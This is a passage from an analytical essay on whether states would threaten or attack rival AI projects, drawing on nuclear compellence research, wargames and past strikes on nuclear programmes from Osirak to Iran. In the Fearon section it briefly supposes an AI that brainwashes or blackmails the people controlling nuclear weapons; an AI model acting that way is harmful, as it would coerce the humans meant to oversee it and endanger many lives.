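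Even a well-aimed threat could fail. A government that expects the winner of the race to dominate everyone else may prefer a 69 per cent chance of finishing to the certainty of coming second. The rival is more likely to hold back if the demand is narrow, if it can comply without giving up AI altogether, and if the threatening state accepts the same limit on its own laboratories.

### What players do in exercises

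No American or Chinese leader is known to have faced a decision like this, so researchers ask other people to play the part. RAND has run hundreds of simulations about AGI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on a scenario called Two Moonshots, explains that participants face an urgent crisis for American security or the economy that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them through what the crisis means and what the president should do.

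In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, China has taken the lead in AI for cyber operations. Over six runs, participants favoured an aggressive American response. This is worrying because the players had time to talk and nothing to lose by being patient. But an aggressive response can fall well short of an attack on a Chinese laboratory.

The game Intelligence Rising produced more direct evidence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. Burdette and Demelash instead expect that a country with AGI is more likely to attack, to keep its monopoly. Cyber Surprise can't show which view is right, because it puts the United States behind from the start and so doesn't test what a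 leader would do.

The small number of groups is another limitation. If each group had an even chance of choosing either of two responses, four groups would all choose the same one about one time in eight. Running a scenario more often helps only a little when every group gets the same briefing, because a detail that the designers invented may be driving all the results. The players in Robot Insurgency also had to recommend only an American response, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would have reacted.

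The players also know that nobody will die. This may make them more willing to attack than real leaders would be, or it may spare them the fear and exhaustion that lead people to make worse decisions in a real crisis. Role-play is a poor way to estimate the chance of war, but a good way to find out what information people would want but lack in a crisis. The participants in Robot Insurgency asked for faster ways to find out who was responsible, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan made before the crisis. Those requests are useful even if no real president would behave as the players did.

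## Would a nuclear threat be believed, and does AI change nuclear deterrence?

Bombing a data centre might gain only a few months, so a government might look for a threat frightening enough to stop its rival without an attack. A nuclear threat would be frightening enough, but the rival would have good reason to suspect a bluff. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities even after suffering a first strike, so both know that a government that carried out the threat would probably get its own country destroyed.

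Suppose giving in to the rival would do a state harm v, and a nuclear war would do it harm K. The state would deliberately start a nuclear war only if v were greater than K. If losing the AI race would do 5 units of harm and a nuclear war 100, no sensible leader would start one.

Schelling's answer was the threat that leaves something to chance. Instead of promising to start a war, a state does things that make one more likely, such as putting its nuclear forces on alert, until neither side can be sure of stopping what follows. If r is the chance of war, and the rival gives way whenever war doesn't break out, the state does better to run the risk than to give in as long as

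r < v/K

In the example, it could accept a risk of up to 5 per cent. A threat that carries a 3 per cent risk may be quite believable, even if nobody would believe the same threat at 100 per cent.

The rival can run risks too. In his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. If, for example, stopping a Chinese project is worth 5 to the United States but finishing it is worth 8 to China, and both fear nuclear war equally, China can accept more risk. A government that expects superintelligence to make it rich and safe will accept a high risk of war to keep its project.

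For someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, v is at least as large as K, and almost any risk is worth running to prevent it. The coalition that Yudkowsky imagines would therefore not be bluffing. But a government that shared this belief would not be building the system, so the target will believe the threat only if it accepts that its enemies sincerely hold an opinion it considers wrong. It may instead decide that their talk of extinction is an excuse for holding it back.

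Leaders also seem to gamble less than Schelling's theory suggests. The political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) argue in *Standoffs* that leaders prefer to stay in control of events and seldom do what would make a nuclear threat believable. Nuclear-armed states made a show of force in 78 per cent of the disputes in the study, and other states in 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

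### Stopping a programme that already exists

A demand to shut down an existing AI project is a case of compellence. Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear weapons are bad at this, even though they are good at deterring attacks on the country that owns them:

- They can destroy a city or a territory but can't capture it, and most compellent threats are about getting hold of something.
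- Using them would be enormously costly. Other countries might impose sanctions, form hostile alliances or build nuclear weapons of their own.
- The state making the demand rarely has its survival at stake.

The first reason hardly applies to AI, because the threatening state wants to stop the project and doesn't need to capture it. But a conventional missile can also wreck a data centre, so a nuclear threat looks unnecessary. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) say that a workable conventional option makes a nuclear threat less credible. They also consider the nuclear balance, the threatening state's vulnerability, how much each side cares, and whether the threatening state feels bound by the norm against using nuclear weapons.

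The consequences of using nuclear weapons would be as severe in a dispute over AI as in any other. Nuclear threats may be more believable, though, when a government thinks its survival is at stake. If it sincerely believed that a rival's AI would soon leave it defenceless, its threats would be much easier to believe than threats made to recover some hostages.

### Counting nuclear threats

Political scientists have tried to find out from past crises whether nuclear weapons help states get their way, and have reached opposite answers.

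Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when states made demands backed by threats of force. Counting each pair of states separately gives 242 cases, and in 49 of them the threatening state had nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatening state didn't have to use force. Nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent. When only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, which ought to make success easiest, it succeeded 16 per cent of the time.

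After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimate that threats succeed 29 per cent of the time with nuclear weapons and 41 per cent without. The difference could be due to chance, so these figures don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons don't help. The United States could not make North Korea return a captured American ship in 1968 or make Iran free the American embassy hostages in 1979, although neither country would have given up anything vital to its security by complying.

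Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studies 52 pairings of states from 20 crises and finds that the side with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a crisis between nuclear powers. His explanation fits the formula above. A state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so its K is smaller and it can accept more risk. Charles Glaser, reviewing Kroenig's work for H-Diplo/ISSF, thinks Kroenig has not answered the older argument that superiority counts for little under mutual assured destruction, because both countries would be ruined anyway.

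The results differ mainly because the two sides count different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85 per cent of the crises in the database Kroenig uses contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for instance, American planes carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union complained. Kroenig counts this as an American victory, although the United States had demanded nothing from Moscow.

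Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, also object to how Kroenig derives 52 observations from 20 crises. The Cuban missile crisis appears twice, as an American victory and as a Soviet defeat. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed although the United States had more nuclear weapons. But Kroenig compares the Soviet arsenal separately with those of Britain and France, ignoring their American ally, so Berlin produces four observations in favour of superiority. When Sechser and Fuhrmann correct for alliances, the advantage of superiority disappears. They add that across the 20 crises, the superior and inferior sides won at similar rates.

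Kroenig had criticised their data first, calling their results "nothing short of bizarre" on the blog Duck of Minerva because neither military strength nor the stakes predicted who succeeded, and in some versions of the analysis weaker states did better. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that his own data also show no clear effect of conventional strength. Odd results aren't a good enough reason to throw out a dataset. A better objection, illustrated in another Duck of Minerva post, is that success rates ignore how much each state demands. Suppose a strong state demands 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, a weak state demands 30 per cent, and each gets its way half the time. Their success rates are equal, but the strong state gains three times as much on average.

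Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states were fighting over more important things and found that they weren't. Territory or leadership was at stake in 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands, compared with 72 per cent of other states' demands. These figures don't show how much each state asked for within a dispute, so the objection still partly holds. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* points to another possible bias, which is that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons.

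Later work has mostly weakened the case for superiority. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that having weapons that could survive an attack mattered more than having more of them, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023) reports that the advantage shrinks as the gap between arsenals grows, because a much weaker state usually gives in before a crisis starts, and one that doesn't must care a great deal about the dispute. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) rejects the case altogether and says its supporters use history selectively.

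Most demands by nuclear-armed states involve no nuclear threat, so neither side was really counting nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser find nuclear threats in only six of about fifty relevant cases in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. When they searched the period since 1945 for demands that a state had backed with an explicit or implied nuclear threat, they found ten.

| | What they count | Cases | Result |
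|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Demands backed by a threat of force | 242, of which 49 by nuclear states | 20% success for nuclear states, 32% for others |
| Kroenig | Pairs of nuclear-armed states in a crisis | 52, from 20 crises | The side with more weapons is more likely to win |
| Downes and Glaser | Demands backed by a nuclear threat | 10 | 30% success |

Three successes in ten cases are too few to pin down the true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. None of the three resembles asking a nuclear-armed equal to give up its most important technology. Japan surrendered in 1945, after the United States had dropped an atomic bomb and threatened more. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962 and got something in return. China returned to border talks in 1969, after Soviet officials had asked other governments how they would react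 to a nuclear strike on Chinese nuclear sites. Japan could not retaliate, and the demands on the Soviet Union and China were fairly limited.

### Warning the rival or surprising it

Downes and Glaser explain the mixed record by whether the target expected the threat. A target that expected it could have backed out earlier, so if it carries on, it has probably already decided that the prize is worth the risk. The outcome then depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. If the threat is a surprise, the target has to reconsider whether to carry on, and a big nuclear advantage is more likely to matter. The published version of their study, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), keeps this distinction.

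This creates a dilemma about when to threaten an AI project. Yudkowsky wants the allies to announce their intentions early, so that nobody goes to war by mistake. An early warning may well deter a government that isn't very committed to building superintelligence, but the governments that ignore it will be the most determined, and repeating the threat is unlikely to change their minds. A sudden threat might frighten such a government more, but it would arrive after the project had begun, leaving little time for either side to correct a mistake. It would also work best against a country that couldn't retaliate, and China and the United States both could.

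### Fearon's case that AI will not disarm anyone

A state would have much stronger reasons to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were about to destroy its second-strike capability. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that this will happen, because AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed practically all of a country's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived.

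A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. This takes thousands of steps that the attacker can never rehearse under real conditions. An air traffic system can be just as complicated, but its operators can fix the faults that daily use reveals.

Destroying every warhead in a large arsenal would require extremely high reliability. As a rough example, if a country has 200 warheads and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, and on average two survive. Even at 99.9 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is 18 per cent. The attacker would also have to trust those percentages, and Fearon doesn't see how even a very capable AI could estimate them reliably without real tests.

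A cyberattack might get around this, because one flaw in a command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon proposes air-gapping critical systems, which means physically separating them from outside networks. Commanders could also use printed tables of random codes. Even if an attack on the command system succeeded, its effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before anyone repaired the damage.

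Randomness protects the defender in a similar way. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, no amount of intelligence will reveal the choice in advance. A missile that changes course unpredictably is hard to intercept for much the same reason, and cheap decoys make interception even harder.

Even a perfect missile shield would not end nuclear deterrence, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs past governments determined to stop them, and that a country could hide small nuclear devices inside its rival's territory beforehand. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, is already partly a response to American missile defence. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. These options are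 good reasons to expect deterrence to survive, though few people would want to live in a world where countries had adopted all of them.

Fearon concludes that coming second in a race to AGI would not be a military catastrophe. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and it has kept them despite American superiority. If AGI made the United States vastly richer than China, China would still have at least that much protection. He therefore thinks the fear of a rival's AGI doesn't justify an intensive arms race or what he calls "preemptive attacks", though most would be preventive.

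### Where the argument stops

Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. He thinks it is unhelpful to assume that AGI could do anything physics permits, because the only rational policy would then be to destroy all AGI work everywhere, by force if necessary. He means this as a criticism of the assumption, but Yudkowsky proposes something close to that policy. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten people. His argument responds to the fear of domination, so someone who fears loss of control can accept all of it and still want the project stopped.

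Coming second could also hurt a country badly without threatening its survival. Fearon allows that better targeting might help whoever gets AGI first to seize or defend disputed territory, and gives the example of China disabling American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would be a serious loss for the United States, but v would be far smaller than if the country itself were in danger, so a nuclear threat to prevent it would be harder to believe.

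### Deterrence could weaken without disappearing

An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how AI could threaten weapons that now depend on hiding. AI could combine readings from many sensors to detect a submarine's wake or tiny changes in water temperature, and it could continuously track missiles on trucks and trains. Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines through narrow passages.

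The article nevertheless predicts that the contest between hiders and finders will speed up, and that the finders will never win for good. AI can also help the hiders by running drones that imitate a submarine or by feeding false images into a satellite's data. A country might gain a decisive lead for a while, but would find it hard to know that it had one.

Even so, an attacker doesn't need a perfect first strike to benefit. Suppose that better sensors and missile defences reduced K, the harm of nuclear war to the United States, from 100 to 25. With v at 5, the risk it could accept in a crisis would rise from 5 to 20 per cent. Whether K would fall that far depends on the same question that divides Kroenig and Glaser. Cutting the number of warheads that reach American cities from 200 to 10 would save a great many lives, but ten destroyed cities would still be far worse than anything the country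 has experienced. A president would probably treat the two outcomes as much closer in severity than the warhead counts imply.

Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, but thinks the threatened state would respond by making its weapons harder to destroy. The danger is partly one of timing, because new software that gets more out of existing sensors could arrive in months, while a new class of submarine takes years to build. However, the threatened state can use decoys and change its routines more quickly, and the attacker also needs time to turn an idea into working weapons. A short period of doubt about whether the state's weapons would survive therefore seems more plausible than a long period of helplessness.

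The responses could also be dangerous. The Modern War Institute's article warns that the Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, might lead rivals to automate their retaliation. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on launch authority if an attack cuts off the leadership. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Some American analysts want an AI version for the United States, partly to make its threats more credible. Automation makes a threat believable by removing the person who might decide not to carry it out. But it also leaves much more to chance than a leader might choose to in a crisis, since a faulty sensor or a successful hack could set off the retaliation.

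### A threat that depends on what both sides believe

Leaders may act on a fear that Fearon considers unfounded. Miles Brundage, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

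There is a little experimental evidence on how officials might react. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes crisis games run in 2023 with 29 experienced national security professionals. Some knew how far a nuclear-armed rival had adopted AI and others didn't. The two groups' first responses did not differ significantly, and most players combined diplomacy with other measures. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few players only a very large difference would have shown up. The scenario also gave both countries a secure second-strike capability, so no player had to decide what to do while losing one.

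A nuclear threat by a government in that position would be useful only while its weapons still worked, so it would have to make the threat before the rival's AI was finished, when the evidence was still uncertain. The rival would also have to understand how frightened the government was. If American officials agreed with Fearon that their AI could never disarm China, they might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, even though Chinese leaders believed they were about to lose their only protection. Washington could reduce that danger by taking Chinese fears seriously even if it did not share them, for example by accepting limits on missile defence or on tracking Chinese submarines.

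## What happened when states threatened or attacked nuclear programmes?

Governments have attacked and threatened one another's nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and both supporters and opponents of force against AI projects cite the results. Fuhrmann's survey *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written before the recent attacks on Iran, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The earliest target was a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it in November 1943 and delayed production by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

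### The American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in every country and inspect for cheating, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and rejected the plan. Accepting it would have meant stopping the Soviet programme and trusting the United States to disarm later, which is a version of the commitment problem.

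Bertrand Russell wanted a Western alliance to demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and to go to war if it refused. Until 1947 he generally said that the Soviet Union would probably give way. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall him as having proposed preventive nuclear strikes, but most of what he said was more conditional. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, examines more than a dozen of his public statements from 1945 to 1948 and finds none that recommends attacking the Soviet Union whatever it did.

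In October 1945 Russell set out four conditions that would justify such a war. Peaceful persuasion had to have failed, the war had to be winnable without exhausting everyone, the world government behind it had to be democratic, and its purpose had to be a system that made later wars less likely. The second condition would be much harder to meet once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, so he wanted the West to act soon.

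Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early war would do 10 units of harm, a later nuclear war would do 100, and Soviet leaders are 70 per cent likely to give in to a threat. The threat then has an expected harm of 3 units, so it is worth making if the chance of a later nuclear war is otherwise above 3 per cent. If the Soviets are only 20 per cent likely to give in, the threshold rises to 8 per cent. But if the early war would do 50 units of harm, the two thresholds become 15 and 40 per cent. Russell's argument can therefore hold even if Soviet leaders are unlikely to give in, but it is much weaker if the early war would be very destructive.

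Russell became more pessimistic. In May 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he told a correspondent, Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", and still recommended the threat. Perkins considers this far worse than his earlier position, because making a demand while expecting a refusal amounts to recommending war. That November, Russell told an audience at Westminster School that if Soviet aggression continued, the choice lay between war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, and submission. He preferred the first. Newspapers reported that he had called for an atomic attack, and he denied having urged immediate war.

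Russell's later accounts are inconsistent. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1959 he told the BBC it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, and said that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. In his autobiography he said he had forgotten his earlier advice until Marseille published the letter. Perkins doubts this, because Russell's 1953 denial referred readers to an earlier letter in which he had admitted hoping that threats would work. Perkins suspects that Russell wanted to draw attention away from what he had told Marseille. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz is more sympathetic and thinks that Russell's denials were honest and his later recollections muddled.

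Blitz also compares Russell with Albert Einstein, who wanted a world government just as much. Einstein would have invited the Soviet Union to join, gone ahead without it if it refused, and kept trying to bring it in. Russell considered only early war, late war and submission, which left out something like Einstein's approach. As Perkins points out, Russell also underestimated the chances of peaceful coexistence, which is roughly what happened. This outcome does not prove the threat would have been a mistake, because the superpowers came close enough to war over Cuba that the risk may well have been above 3 per cent.

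The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured attacking the Soviet Union without delay. In 1950 he reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" This reasoning is sound if war is certain and the enemy is getting stronger, but if war is merely possible, attacking starts a war that might never have happened.

According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of striking first became widespread among those who planned for a possible Soviet air attack, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans were not supposed to start wars. When the Secretary of the Navy publicly supported a war for peace in August 1950, the government disowned his remarks. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Department of Defense, gives this moral aversion as probably the main reason the United States did not use its nuclear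 monopoly. It also mentions the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was less reckless than Hitler.

There were military reasons too. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. By 1950 the Soviet Union had its own bombs, and Time's *Background For War* estimated that it had between 10 and 60, all hidden. The magazine expected the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe while the two sides bombed each other, and called preventive war "a blunder of tragic proportions". The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that American officials took the idea seriously into the 1950s, but felt the country was too weak for a showdown until it had rearmed. Russell's argument depended on a short war with few losses, which was probably never possible.

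### China, 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy considered force against China's nuclear programme far more seriously than his advisers later admitted. Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified documents to trace the planning in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable".

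In April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. The options ranged from propaganda to sabotage, blockade, air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But the covering memo called open force "unrealistic", partly because China could sign under pressure and then break the treaty. A threat used to make a state sign a treaty has to remain effective for as long as the treaty lasts.

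The Joint Chiefs thought any of this would work better with Soviet help. The Soviet Union had fallen out with China, so in July Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow raise the matter with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether China would just shoot down the planes.

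No civilian official had yet studied in detail what an attack would achieve. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China would remain far more vulnerable to the United States than the United States was to China. In April 1964 he finished a study of the attack itself. He saw some advantages, chiefly that India and Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. But he thought an attack would delay the Chinese programme by perhaps four or five years. The Americans might not know about all the sites, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

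On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action, and the president agreed. He was running for re-election as the candidate of peace. His advisers sounded out Moscow once more, but the Soviet ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

The test showed how little American intelligence had understood about China's programme. Analysts had expected a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou, and in August they had said that China would not test before the end of the year. The bomb used enriched uranium instead. Much of it probably came from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts thought was behind schedule, although it had begun producing suitable material in January. Robert Johnson had thought that saboteurs from Taiwan might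 be able to destroy the site at Baotou, but that would have left the enrichment plant untouched.

Burr and Richelson conclude that attacking China's nuclear programme would "undoubtedly have done far more harm than good". China did not use its bomb to coerce its neighbours, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years of its first test. But "undoubtedly" is too strong. George Rathjens, an official at the American arms control agency, thought Robert Johnson had given too little weight to the chance of preventing other countries from following China, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Delaying China's bomb by four or five years might only have postponed India's test, though.

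### Two Israeli raids

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that France had supplied for peaceful purposes and that international inspectors were monitoring. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel had tried diplomacy first, as History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* notes. Afterwards Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them to destroy Israel.

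Many people count the Osirak raid as the great success of preventive force. According to an article quoted on Duck of Minerva, it halted Iraq's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out". Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on Iraqi sources, finds instead that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. Despite this and a great deal of inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb ten years later.

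A defender of the raid can accept all of this and argue that the raid helped precisely by forcing Iraq to use a slower method. Farley observes in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear* that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that the war that followed effectively ended its nuclear programme. But Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium, which would mean there was much less of a threat to delay.

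Part of the disagreement is about how far ahead to look. Suppose that without the raid, Iraq had a 30 per cent chance of deciding to build a bomb and would have needed eight years, and that after the raid it was certain to try but needed twelve. After ten years, the raid has cut the chance of an Iraqi bomb from 30 per cent to zero, but after fifteen it has raised the chance from 30 to 100 per cent. The raid looks good in hindsight because the 1991 war came before Iraq could build a bomb, but Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait.

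Fuhrmann notes that the 1991 bombing also left some Iraqi nuclear sites undamaged, partly because the Americans didn't know about them. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

Israel's raid on Syria in September 2007 was more successful. It destroyed an unfinished reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister had asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, but Bush refused because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a country without warning or public justification. Israel then bombed it itself, and few governments condemned the attack. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide what had been there, and there is no public evidence that it started again.

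Israel did not officially admit to the attack for more than ten years. Its silence let the Syrian government ignore the raid without appearing weak.

### Iran, by code and by bomb

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the model for covert sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Outside analysts estimate that Iran lost about a thousand, roughly a tenth of those at the site. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium continued to grow.

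Stuxnet did not lead to war. For some time the Iranians apparently did not know that anyone was attacking them, so they had nobody to retaliate against and no demand to consider. The case is therefore good evidence that a state can sabotage a rival's programme without starting a war, but poor evidence that it can make the rival give the programme up.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran in a 12-day campaign that destroyed or badly damaged all of its enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, but has never let inspectors see it. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that inspectors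 do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

They also do not know what has happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The agency's latest estimate, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, the day the campaign began. By the agency's usual measure, this would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In September 2026 the agency said that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

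The campaign did not settle the dispute. A new war broke out on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit Iranian nuclear sites again. At the UN Security Council in October, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By November he was asking for what a report called "incremental steps" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

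It is too early to call the bombing a success or a failure. Iran can enrich much less uranium than before, and there is no public sign that it has built a bomb. But until June 2025, inspectors could say roughly how much uranium it had, and the bombing took away much of the attackers' ability to tell what Iran was doing with its remaining capacity. If the attackers now fear a hidden programme, they may feel they have to attack again on weaker evidence.

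### When states attack, and whether it helps

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, which avoids picking cases to suit an argument. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they felt threatened because they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

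A history of violent conflict between two countries is one of the main warning signs that one will target the other's nuclear programme. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, records that other researchers reran the analysis and got the same coefficient for this factor, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The plausible range is about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is very probably real but its size is quite uncertain. The researchers used the original data, so they confirmed the calculations but did not test the judgements about which cases to count.

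The finding about retaliation is harder to reconcile with the individual cases. Fuhrmann himself writes that the likely consequences helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China, and later North Korea. In 1994 the American defence secretary, William Perry, was prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's programme, but a diplomatic agreement temporarily ended the crisis. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. India dropped plans to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. A dataset that counts serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks includes these cases, so it may be more useful for explaining why governments consider attacking than why they decide against it.

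These findings suggest that the United States has some characteristics of a likely attacker of China. The two countries fought each other in Korea, and Fuhrmann finds that every country attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic. A Chinese attack on the United States, a democracy, would be more unusual, though a dozen or so cases are weak evidence for ruling it out.

*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, examines whether bombing slows the spread of nuclear weapons. The evidence is bound to be weak, because Germany lost the Second World War, Iraq lost the Gulf War and Syria collapsed into civil war, so in each case something else might have stopped the programme anyway. Attackers also choose their targets. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility, as Fuhrmann points out, and neither was close to a bomb, so success against them is a poor guide to success against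 a country with many sites.

Suppose an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each site that matters. It will stop a programme with one such site nine times in ten. If there are six, it will destroy them all only 53 per cent of the time, provided it knows that all six exist.

### How far AI resembles a nuclear programme

American analysts misjudged China's first bomb, American pilots missed Iraqi nuclear sites they had not been told about, and the IAEA cannot locate a plant that Iran has declared. AI projects should be even harder to watch, because nuclear programmes, unlike AI projects, need uranium, which inspectors can weigh, and plants that have few other uses. A government trying to judge what a rival's data centre is for would be unwise to expect better results.

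Like data centres, nuclear sites have been attacked despite their civilian uses. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian nuclear power station while Iran was still building it. But few people depended on those unfinished or experimental reactors, whereas a working data centre may serve banks and television channels, as the attacks in the Gulf and Ukraine showed. Attacking one can therefore do more harm, which also matters for the law.

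Another difference is that governments ran the nuclear programmes described here, so a threat reached the people who could stop them. A threat over AI would have to persuade a government to restrain private companies. The government might refuse because of the economic cost, though it would have less prestige at stake than if it were giving up a weapons programme.

The greatest difference between the nuclear and AI cases may be speed. Nearly ten years passed between Mao's decision to build a bomb and the first Chinese test, which gave Robert Johnson time to write a study of more than 200 pages and his superiors time to reconsider. Leaders facing an AI breakthrough might have weeks. Johnson expected an attack to delay China by four or five years. A delay that long would be enormously valuable in AI, but a rival could restore a copied model far sooner than China could have rebuilt an enrichment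 plant.

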